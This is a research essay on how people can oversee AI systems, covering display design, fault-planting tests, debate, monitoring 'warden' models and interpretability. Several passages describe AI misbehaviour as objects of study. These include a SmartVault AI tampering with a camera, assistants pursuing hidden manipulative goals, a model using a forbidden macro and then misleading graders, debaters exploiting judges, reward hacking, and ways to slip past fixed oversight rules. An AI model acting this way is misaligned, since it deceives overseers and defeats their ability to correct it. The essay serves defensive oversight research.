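| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's total number of changes roughly tripled, while its pool of reviewers grew by only half. These figures imply that about nine times as many changes went through without any human review. But people also did more reviewing in total, and the number of changes that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds. Reviewers did not simply approve AI-written changes, which received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to review than other changes of similar size by the same author.

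This is real evidence against the fear that thinner human review quickly leads to broken software. Whether it shows that oversight still works depends on what a revert measures. For a revert to happen, a change must have a serious fault, someone must notice it afterwards, and they must undo the change instead of patching it. Roughly,

revert rate = *d* × *n* × *u*

where *d* is the share of changes with a serious fault, *n* is the chance that someone notices, and *u* is the chance that they then undo the change. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, people notice half of the faults, and they undo half of those. The revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% and people notice only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 1%. Weaker review could plausibly have both effects, because people who have never read a piece of code may take longer to trace a problem to it.

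Patching could also hide faults. In He and colleagues' model, bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for changes overall, and they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but acknowledge that reverts don't capture many defects and security incidents, or code that becomes harder to maintain.

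A more reassuring explanation is that the AI may have written better code, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. The company would then have lost little by reading less, at least for ordinary bugs. But reverts are least informative about the harm that oversight most needs to prevent. A change that secretly copied customer records to an outside server would break nothing, so nobody would have reason to undo it until they discovered the leak. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch, which would measure oversight much more directly than counting reverts.

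## Displays that widen what the human can take in

A reviewer who overlooks a missing refund in a short function already has all the data she needs on her screen, but seeing it in a different form might help her. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly in power stations, aircraft and military control rooms. They have drawn many readings as a single shape, displayed a machine's reasons next to its advice, marked the items that deserve attention, and condensed long records. All of these methods can shrink an uptake gap, but most also leave out some information, which can open an access gap.

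### A water tank drawn as a funnel

Traditional control panels give each sensor its own dial. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, use shoe-tying to show why this is a problem. In their example, you would tie your shoes by typing commands to two robot arms while watching 15 dials, which separately show the *x*, *y* and *z* positions of each lace, each arm and the shoe. You would know every position but struggle to tell that a lace had snapped.

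Their alternative, ecological interface design, starts from the rules a system obeys when it works properly, such as the conservation of mass. A fault breaks at least one of these rules, so an operator who can see all of them may notice a fault that nobody predicted. Designers can write alarms and procedures only for faults they have thought of.

Vicente and Rasmussen applied the idea to DURESS, a simulated plant in which two pumps and six valves feed two heated reservoirs. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while meeting an outside demand for water. The volume *V* in each reservoir follows

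d*V*/d*t* = (*W*ᵢₙ − *W*ₒᵤₜ) / *ρ*

where *W*ᵢₙ and *W*ₒᵤₜ are the masses of water flowing in and out each second, and *ρ* is the density of water. The display draws this equation as a funnel. The width of the top is the inflow, the width of the bottom is the outflow, and the height of the water is the volume. When the flows are equal, the side of the funnel stands upright and the water level should stay where it is. When the bottom is wider than the top, the level should fall.

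Suppose the inflow and outflow both read 6 units but the water level keeps dropping. Because the flows are equal, the side of the funnel on the display is upright, which means the level should be steady. The operator can therefore see that water is escaping by a route that neither flow reading includes. On a conventional panel, she would have to think of comparing three dials to notice this.

A second funnel does the same for energy. Between the two funnels, a diagonal line represents the formula for temperature,

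*T* = *E* / (*V* × *ρ* × *c*)

where *E* is the energy stored in the water and *c* is its specific heat capacity. If the temperature drifts, the operator first checks whether the diagonal has changed its slope. If it has, the volume has changed and she should look at the water funnel. If it hasn't, the cause is in the energy funnel, where separate bars show the heat from the heater and the heat in the incoming water. She can get from "too hot" to the faulty part in a few glances, without doing any calculation.

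Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, justify the use of shapes with evidence that perception is fast and handles many things at once, while reasoning is slow and occasionally goes badly wrong. In an experiment by Egon Brunswik, people who judged a size by eye were rarely exactly right but always close. People who calculated it were exactly right more often, but their answers varied more than ten times as much. The funnel relies on the same ability that lets people get the gist of a photograph, but its designer has made the gist depend on the details that matter.

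### Who benefits from an ecological display

In the first test on DURESS, novices and experts in thermal-hydraulics watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds and then diagnosed its condition. They used either the new display or a conventional one that showed only the component settings and the temperatures and flows they had to maintain. They had no training in diagnosing faults, no feedback, and no warning of which faults to expect.

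People made better diagnoses with the ecological display, but it was mostly experts who benefited. People who remembered the flows and balances accurately also tended to diagnose accurately, while memory for the component settings made no significant difference. Vicente and Rasmussen concluded that the display worked because it matched how experts already understood the system. The display seems to have helped people use their knowledge of physics more than it made up for a lack of it.

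Practice may also matter. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month study in which people started up, ran and shut down a later version of DURESS and dealt with routine and unusual faults. Individuals differed a great deal, but overall the ecological display helped them detect faults faster, diagnose them more accurately and correct them faster.

The approach can also help people check a machine's advice. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, tested it in a simulated air traffic control task. Sixteen people supervised automated advice that was sometimes bad because the system's data were wrong. The display showed which headings and speeds would keep an aircraft clear of the others, and one version also linked each restriction to the aircraft that caused it. With these links, participants detected and diagnosed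 faults significantly better when the traffic was complex. They could compare the advice with the situation itself instead of relying on the system's explanation.

Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that designers of these displays must know the rules that govern a system before they can draw those rules, that noisy sensors make the rules look slightly broken even in normal operation, and that some important quantities can't be measured. With only the bare minimum of sensors, an ecological display also loses its advantage over a conventional diagram in diagnosing faults.

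For many AI systems, the first requirement is the hardest to meet. A plant controller can't violate conservation of mass, however many sensors it reads. A few programs have similar rules, and a display that showed charges minus refunds next to the customer's balance would immediately reveal the missing refund. But most of what a coding agent does isn't governed by such an equation, so a harmful change may not alter any shape on the screen.

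### Showing the plan, the reasons and the expected outcome

When a system has no simple rules to draw, a designer can display the AI's own account of what it is doing. The most influential scheme is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and other US Army researchers adapted from the three levels of situation awareness. The first level of the display shows the AI's goal and current plan, the second its reasons, and the third the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that prediction is. A system that routes drones might show that it is sending drone 3 to the harbour, that drone 3 is the nearest one with a camera, and that the drone should arrive in six minutes, give or take two.

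Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested this model with people who commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an AI recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants judged the plans more accurately and trusted the AI more when the display showed more of its reasoning and predictions. Their workload and response times did not increase, although earlier research had found that transparency increased both.

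This is good evidence that an explanation can justify the screen space it takes up. It is weaker evidence about wider observation, because the AI's mistakes came from lacking outside information that the participants had, such as the commander's intentions. A person who knows that the harbour is off limits can reject the plan just by reading it. But if only the AI knows what makes the plan dangerous, she can spot the danger only if the AI includes that information in the display.

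Other experiments on the model had mixed results. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which transparency again improved performance without necessarily raising workload. Trust rose with transparency but stopped rising once the display included uncertainty, which is probably good. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), people seemed to find the interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, even though they performed better. A company that chooses displays based on what users like might therefore remove useful information about uncertainty.

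More explanation can also do harm. In one Army experiment, seeing an AI's reasoning made operators less complacent, but adding ambiguous information made them more complacent. In a follow-up where operators knew more about their surroundings, seeing the reasoning had little effect. In another Army test, trust grew in one group, but none of the displays improved participants' answers to questions about the situation. Higher trust is therefore a poor sign that a display has improved oversight.

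An explanation helps only if it is true. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions, and that their reports can conceal failures. Someone who reads such an explanation carefully may end up worse informed than someone who ignores it. (The theorem that informing a human can make an AI defer less is a separate problem, which arises even when all the information is true.)

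### Cues that draw attention away from everything else

Attention cues and ranked alerts require less effort from the overseer than explanations do. An arrow on a headset points to a vehicle, or a dashboard lists the ten most suspicious events of the past hour, so she doesn't have to search the rest. A one-word hint helped Rensink's observers in the same way. Cues can also help her handle alarm floods, provided someone ranks the alarms correctly.

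But a cue can make people worse at finding whatever it doesn't mark. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that cues helped people detect expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. This effect, called attentional tunnelling, was weaker when the cues were only partly reliable, and people then noticed more of the unexpected targets near a cued object. In the engine-monitoring experiment, constant reliability also led people to miss more. Making an alert system more accurate may therefore make its remaining omissions harder to catch.

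Cues can also mislead people about the thing they mark. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 people search a room for one object among 48, some with the help of automated cues in an augmented-reality headset. The cues generally made the search faster and more accurate, but wrong cues could be too persuasive.

A simple calculation shows when alerts are worthwhile. If alerts mark a share *c* of all problems, the overseer's overall rate of detection is

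*c* × *h*(marked) + (1 − *c*) × *h*(unmarked)

where *h* is the share of each kind that she catches. Suppose she catches 60% of problems without alerts. With them, she catches 95% of the marked problems but only 30% of the others. If the alerts mark 80% of problems, her overall rate rises to 82%. If they mark 40%, it falls to 56%, and she would do better with no alerts at all. The break-even point is about 46%.

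The average can also hide a serious weakness. Even when the alerts mark 80% of problems, she misses 70% of the unmarked ones, up from 40% without alerts. If the unmarked problems are mostly strange new failures, or actions an AI has learned to take without triggering an alert, the alerts have made her less likely to catch the problems where human oversight matters most.

One remedy is to make people do part of the work. In *Fault management in supervisory control*, thirty maritime students diagnosed disturbances with one of two support tools. With one tool, they entered the symptoms before receiving advice, and with the other, they received the correct action directly. The advice was the same, but students who received it directly took more incorrect actions. Entering the symptoms presumably made the others look at the system. It also takes time, so this remedy is better suited to approving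 actions on a screen than to supervising a moving car.

The same research found that false alarms slowed people's problem-solving, and that people tended to deal with disturbances one at a time, even when a fault was spreading from one subsystem to the next. A ranked list of alerts could encourage this habit by leading operators to finish the first item before looking at the second. Grouping alerts that probably share a cause would suit spreading faults better.

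### Summaries and replay

Someone who supervises an AI agent usually gets a summary of what it did. A good summary saves her from reading thousands of words, but she doesn't see what it leaves out. Unless she can open the original record at the relevant point, the summary replaces an uptake gap with an access gap.

Replay tools record what an AI system did and let the overseer go through it at her own pace. AGDebugger, a research tool that Will Epperson and colleagues presented in 2025, does this for teams of AI agents. A user can pause the team, look through an overview of its messages, return to an earlier point, edit a message and run the work again from there. In a study with 14 people, going back and changing messages proved important for finding out why the agents had failed. But the participants were debugging known failures, which is easier than noticing a problem in work that looks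 finished.

Replay gives the overseer more time to understand an action but no more time to stop it, so it can prevent harm only if the agent's work stays in a test environment until someone has reviewed it. An eight-hour session takes half an hour to watch at sixteen times normal speed, but people can follow fewer things at once as those things move faster. Jumping to the moments when files changed would save more time but would skip whatever the agent read and ignored.

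Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build interfaces that help overseers keep or regain situation awareness, while an agent runs and afterwards. They also recommend adding deliberate friction at important points to interrupt the habit of approving without thinking. They suggest that organisations train overseers to recognise their own fatigue, rotate them through the job, and give them chances to practise the underlying skills. These proposals draw on older research on automation, and the paper does not test them on people who supervise agents.

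### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed overseers through three months of ordinary work, whereas most experiments on displays last an hour or two. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and each had to give feedback on at least five a week. At that minimum, they would have covered about 480 in twelve weeks, or roughly a fifth of the 2,493 interactions.

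The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether it made any difference. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What it did | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by features such as length | Popular, and made the work more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post conversations for the others to discuss | Popular, and created a sense of community |
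| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Valued, but tutors wanted it more often |
| Change to the assistant | Revised its instructions once, using the tutors' feedback | Valued, but tutors wanted continuous changes |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Discussed little; one tutor used it to ask colleagues for advice |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student concerned | Allowed more direct intervention, but students couldn't reply |

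After the changes, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers how well they understood their role and its effects, and the eighth tutor's rating did not change. But all eight remained unsure whether their feedback mattered. The researchers had used the feedback to change the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality first. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can give overseers a sense of impact if their interventions have little visible effect.

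The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One tutor realised they had seen a problem in one chat and "the opposite" in another. A display can't help an overseer recognise an error if nobody has decided what counts as one. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard, or show tutors where they disagree, but someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave.

The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. The most popular feature, the filter, might even have reduced that number. Tutors valued it because it let them concentrate on the most stimulating conversations, but the assistant may have made its worst mistakes in dull ones. The study covered only eight tutors and about three weeks of the new interface, so it can't settle such questions. It suggests that designers should consider whether people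 can bear to use a display for months, because a better layout doesn't help an overseer who has stopped reading.

Tutors also suggested grouping similar conversations so that they could comment on a whole group at once. Faas and colleagues consider summarising each group as well. This would make the work more varied, but tutors would read fewer of the conversations themselves and depend on the accuracy of the summaries.

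### When the AI chooses what the overseer sees

If the overseen AI selects what goes into a summary, an alert list or an explanation, the overseer sees the AI's work as the AI presents it. This is the most serious objection to relying on displays, and it applies even if the AI isn't deceptive. An AI that failed to recognise a danger has no reason to include it in a summary, so the display leaves out the same danger the AI missed when it acted. Similarly, a driverless car that misjudges a pedestrian won't request help.

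Matters are worse if training on human ratings has taught the AI to hide its errors. Mitchell and colleagues observe that current agents control what they reveal of their processing and how. The researchers consider a human in the loop meaningful only "if the human can independently see into the loop".

Engineers can reduce this dependence by fixing in advance what the display must show. A coding tool could list every deleted file, new network connection and change to access permissions, whether or not the agent considers them important. The funnels in DURESS work this way, because their designer chose the variables before the plant ran. The overseer must then trust the designer instead of the AI, as Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge. In their shoelace example, the designer did not think to measure the laces' tension, which would have helped to reveal a break. Fixed rules also leave loopholes.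 An agent can keep a file off the list of deletions by overwriting it with blank space instead of deleting it.

A separate sensor channel gives the overseer information that doesn't pass through the AI. At Three Mile Island, a sensor on the relief valve would have done this. For a software agent, the operating system can keep a log that the agent has no permission to edit.

One independent reading can test several others if a known rule connects them. Suppose an AI reports that 8 units of water are entering a tank each second and 6 are leaving, so the tank should gain 2 units a second. If a separate gauge shows it losing 1 unit a second, 3 units a second are unaccounted for, and either the tank is leaking or at least one of the AI's figures is wrong. To escape notice, a dishonest AI would have to invent figures that agree with a gauge it doesn't control.

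The separate channel must be reliable, and the overseer must look at it. People who are used to one set of instruments struggle to switch to a backup when the first set fails, so putting the independent reading on the main display, next to the AI's figure, is safer than putting it on another screen.

Random samples of the raw record are a cheaper check. The AI can't predict which records the overseer will read, so it can't prepare those records and neglect the rest. If a share *p* of records show evidence of a problem and the overseer reads *n* of them, the chance that she reads at least one with evidence is about

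1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Records that show the problem | If she reads 50 | If she reads 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 3% |

Sampling therefore exposes habits well but is likely to miss a single act. The table also assumes that she recognises the evidence when she reads it. If she recognises it only 40% of the time, reading 300 records gives her a 70% chance, rather than 95%, of catching a problem that shows in 1 record in 100.

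The three methods cover different failures, so a careful organisation would probably use them together. Fixed rules suit dangerous actions that someone can list beforehand, and a separate channel suits facts that something other than the AI can measure. Sampling suits everything else, as long as it happens often. The tutors could have kept their popular filter for three of their five weekly conversations and chosen the other two at random.

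These methods take some of the selection away from the AI, but selection is still necessary because the overseer can't read everything.

### Planting faults to test a display

Researchers can test whether a display restores human parity by planting faults and counting how many the overseers stop in time. Some faults should leave evidence only in the data the AI receives, to test for an access gap. Others should leave evidence on the overseer's screen, but buried among other material, to test for an uptake gap. The system must block any planted fault that an overseer approves, so that the test causes no real harm.

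The test needs three groups of comparable overseers. The first uses the old display and the second uses the new one, both within the real intervention window. The third receives all the evidence and as much time as it wants, which shows how many of the faults people can recognise at all. The share of the gap that the new display closes is then

(*h*(new) − *h*(old)) / (*h*(full) − *h*(old))

where *h* is the share of faults that each group catches. If the three groups catch 40%, 60% and 90% respectively, the new display closes 40% of the gap. Parity would require a figure close to 100%. By this measure, a display can achieve parity without showing the overseer everything the AI sees.

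A test of a display has to count false alarms as well as the faults overseers catch. Suppose that overseers with the old display catch 40% of faults and wrongly object to 5% of harmless actions, while those with the new display catch 60% and wrongly object to 15%. Overseers catch more faults with the new display, but their sensitivity, the *d′* of signal detection theory, is slightly lower, at 1.29 instead of 1.39. They object more readily but are no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, and a manager could have achieved much the same with the old display by telling them to be stricter.

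Some of the planted faults should be ones the display was not built to reveal. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, provides a model. Its experiments included a rare threat that no cue marked, and measured how often people missed it. They also tracked people's eyes, which can help distinguish threats people never looked at from threats they looked at but didn't notice. A better layout might fix the first problem but not the second.

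People miss more faults when faults are rare, as they are in real use, so a realistic test requires many reviews. Reliably detecting an improvement from 40% to 60% in the share of faults caught takes about 95 planted faults per display. If one action in a hundred contains a fault, overseers must review about 9,500 actions with each display. At five conversations each a week, the eight tutors would need more than four and a half years to review that many. Anthropic avoided this problem in its test of permission requests by planting one dangerous command in each of more than a thousand people's sessions. That works for a product with many users, but a control room with six operators would have to plant faults more often and accept results that overstate how many faults the operators would catch in real work.

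Planted faults are also an incomplete test when the overseen AI helps to fill the display, because the AI might report a fault that an outsider planted but leave out its own mistakes. Testers should therefore run sessions in which they instruct the AI to cause a harmless fault and omit it from its summary. If overseers catch the outsiders' faults but miss the ones the AI conceals, the display helps them only as long as the AI cooperates.

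## Questioning an AI about evidence the human has not seen

In everyday work, unlike in a test with a planted fault, nobody knows what an overseer should find, and the decisive evidence may be in a file or sensor reading she never sees. She could question the AI about what she needs to know rather than ask for everything it has seen. Reading an answer takes much less attention than reviewing the evidence behind it, but she needs some way to check whether the answer is true.

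### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, where an AI operates a large number of sensors and machines to protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machines. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and chooses one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

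Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Such a sequence might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. Extra cameras would make this harder, but the owner would be buying them to protect the diamond from her own security system, and a clever enough plan might still fool them all.

Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the AI. An AI that predicts what a tampered camera will show must represent the tampering in some way. If the owner could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", she could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

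Developers would train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the truth, such as clumsy tampering by a weak AI. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator reports, in human terms, where the predictor's calculations locate the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

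| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

They give different answers only in the last case, where people would get the answer wrong. Adding that case to the training data would therefore favour the human simulator, much as an AI can learn to look good from the ratings of people who see less. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of one plausible case where it fails, so they show that a reporter could learn to mislead its owner, but not how often it would.

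### Two debaters and a story the judge hasn't read

If one AI's answer might be false, a second AI can argue against it. Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker AI decides which is right, so the method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with people in every role. The debaters, most from New York University's debate team, read a science-fiction story about 28,000 characters long. The judge had to answer a question about the story without reading it. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted the quotations, so the judge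 knew they matched the story word for word.

The judge could ask questions, and decided when to stop. Her score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*

where *p* is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she prolonged the debate. Becoming 95% sure instead of 90% was worth about 0.08 points, just enough to justify another round. The penalty gave judges a reason to save time, as busy overseers must.

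In a comparison condition, which the researchers call consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories and a similar comparison, with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. The two experiments produced these accuracies:

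| Experiment | Debaters or adviser | Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael and colleagues estimate that judges could have answered at most about 92.5% of the questions correctly, because some were ambiguous. On the measure for testing displays, the human debates closed (84 − 50)/(92.5 − 50), or 80%, of the gap between knowing nothing and having the whole story, while the single adviser closed 56%.

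Debate between GPT-4 models gave no advantage in the 2023 experiment, probably because the models argued badly. They used only about a quarter of their quotation allowance, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one.

Language-model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. This is the most important result for oversight, because training on human approval tends to produce persuasive models. An overseer may be worse off with one persuasive assistant than with a less persuasive one, unless another model or person has a reason to contradict the persuasive assistant. The models in both experiments are long out of date, so the trend matters more than the exact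 percentages.

### Why a short quotation can be enough

Judges in the human debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average, or a little under 1,000 characters. A session ran to about 1,000 words. At 240 words a minute, that takes around four minutes to read, compared with about 20 minutes for the story.

Judges with a single adviser saw more of the story (5.8%) than judges who heard two opposing advisers, but were less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, even if nobody has quoted anything to support it. A single adviser has no opponent, so the judge can't assess its claims this way.

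The three parts of checking a quotation also take very different amounts of work. The software confirms that the words are in the story. The opponent, who has read the surrounding pages, can object if the quotation is out of context. The judge only has to decide whether the quotation settles the question.

The same arrangement could help the developer whose coding agent read thirty files and changed three. She asks whether the change could break anything else. One agent argues that it couldn't, and another quotes two lines from an unchanged file that rely on the old behaviour. A program confirms that the lines exist, so she has the evidence she needs without opening the other 26 files. Debate is well suited to claims like the first agent's, which a single counterexample can disprove, although no quotation could prove that nothing depends on the old behaviour.

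Judges can miss evidence even when it is short. In 38% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25% of them, the judge ended the debate after one round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement. These percentages are rough because they come from only about two dozen mistakes. Judges were also overconfident, since they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

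### Debate when nobody has a hidden text

Later experiments suggest that much of the benefit depends on the debaters having read something the judge hasn't. According to the survey of earlier research in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that without this difference, judges who followed a debate did not consistently do better than judges who simply answered the question. The survey also cites a 2026 finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

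Carro and colleagues then tested debates without a hidden text, using a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Two copies argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers collected 507 judgements from people without expertise in these fields and arranged the questions so that about half the judges would start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

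Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve with a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate therefore did better than a single adviser, as it had in the experiments with stories, and it corrected some judges who had started out wrong. But after hearing both sides, judges still chose the wrong one of two statements 42% of the time. Nobody could check the debaters' claims against a source, which may be one reason accuracy was so much lower than the 84% and 88% with verified quotations. The questions and the judges' starting beliefs were also different.

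A weighted vote among several human judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. An organisation that replaces its human judges with cheaper models to save time therefore can't assume debate will improve the models' accuracy.

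Training AIs through debate adds another difficulty, because the debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved answers to mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In another 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when an AI exploits flaws in how developers score it. These results limit the earlier findings about hidden texts but don't overturn them.

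### Where quotations run out

Some evidence is too spread out to quote. Suppose a pump is slowly failing, and the only sign is a slight upward drift across 10,000 temperature readings, none of which is suspicious alone. A debater could instead offer a calculation, such as that the last thousand readings average 0.3 degrees more than the first thousand, and a program could verify the arithmetic. The judge would then need the other debater to say whether the comparison was fair or the weather had become warmer. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may lead to arguments too complex for the judge to follow. They hope she would then report that she is unsure, but their own judges were overconfident, which makes this doubtful.

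The debaters may also leave out decisive evidence. Evidence usually favours one side, so only one debater has a reason to present it. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence in the story. Better debaters should make this mistake less often. A debate in which both answers are wrong is harder to fix. If one AI argues that a thief came through the door and the other that he came through the window, neither has a reason to mention that an employee took the diamond. The experiments avoided this problem by always giving one debater the correct answer.

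A more basic problem is that verification checks a quotation against a record, which can itself be false. In the experiments, the story was true by definition, but in the SmartVault, both debaters could accurately quote the tampered footage. An overseer would still need a sensor that the AI can't alter, or a debater willing and able to show that the footage is fake.

Debate is also slow. Reading one transcript takes about four minutes, and an instruction to Claude Code leads to about ten actions on average, so debating each action would take the developer about 40 minutes per instruction. She could reserve debates for a few consequential approvals. In Tempe, a person had about four and a half seconds at best to intervene, too little time to read even an opening statement. For decisions like that, people would have to hold the debate in advance, about what the car should do whenever it can't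 classify an object.

### A second AI that warns the user

It is quicker to have another AI follow the conversation and speak up only when something seems wrong. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026) tested this with 120 people. Each participant made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files a coding agent could access, which strategy to present to a company's board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the assisting AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees or gaining access to the user's entire home directory.

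In half the experiment, a second language model, called the warden, read the conversation after each of the AI's messages and either sent the participant private advice or did nothing. It couldn't block anything, and it sent no messages to the first AI. The warden was an older and weaker model than the one it monitored.

The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in file access, 38 in board strategy and 19 in hiring, where it was not statistically significant.

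Warnings also made people more suspicious of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, the warden lowered participants' rate of appropriate decisions by an average of 8.6 points. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook a discussion of the candidates' trade-offs for an attempt to steer the participant. But some of this caution was harmless or even useful. Participants who refused an honest request for access to a folder typically offered to upload the specific files instead.

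Whether a warden is worthwhile depends on how often the AI has a hidden goal. If a successful manipulation and a spoiled honest decision are equally bad, the warden helps when the share of manipulative conversations exceeds

8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 20%

Few people would keep using an assistant that tried to manipulate them that often. If a manipulation does twenty times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 1.2%. Wardens therefore make most sense for decisions such as granting file access, where one bad approval can do great harm and a needless refusal usually doesn't.

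In most of these tasks, the participants had the facts in front of them. They could read both candidates' profiles, and the data on the board strategies showed that the bold one might pay less. The warden helped them resist an AI that was arguing against what they could see, so the experiment is closer to an uptake gap than an access gap. The warden read the same conversation as the participants and could not see the AI's private reasoning. If an AI had left out a dangerous fact without any sign of manipulation, this warden would have had no way to detect the omission. A warden that could also read the files might catch such omissions, but it too would then have wider observation than the human, who would need some way to check its advice. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5.

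### Reading the model's internal activity

The SmartVault's owner wanted to know what the predictor represented, regardless of the answers it gave her. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, are trying to read these representations directly. This work is needed more now because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. An overseer who reads a model's written reasoning may therefore see less of what led to its decision.

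Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that turns a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, into ordinary prose. It consists of two language models. One receives the activations from a single point in a text and describes them in words. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is accurate, which the researchers measure as

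share explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

The finished tools reached between 0.6 and 0.8. This training avoids one of the SmartVault reporter's problems because it doesn't reward a description for matching what a person would have answered.

The tool's descriptions have revealed things that models did not write. In one training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then set a variable stating that it had used none. The descriptions showed the model reasoning about whoever would grade the task and treating the variable as a way to mislead them. None of this reasoning was in its written output, so an overseer without access to the descriptions could not have found it, however carefully they read.

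But the descriptions can be wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, points out that nothing in the training objective requires the descriptions to be legible or accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and tested for it. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely affected the reconstruction, so the two models don't seem to rely on a code hidden in the wording. In another test, Claude was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse and fed the resulting change back into the model. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which is evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

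The researchers also found many false details. Given a text on Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the text never mentioned. It was more reliable on general themes than on specifics, and when a claim recurred over several neighbouring words. However, the researchers could measure these errors only for claims about the text the model was reading, because they could check those against the text and have no similar record of what a model believes. Someone who relies on the tool to learn whether an AI knows the diamond is gone must assume that its accuracy carries over to claims that nobody can check, the same assumption that made the SmartVault's reporter unsafe.

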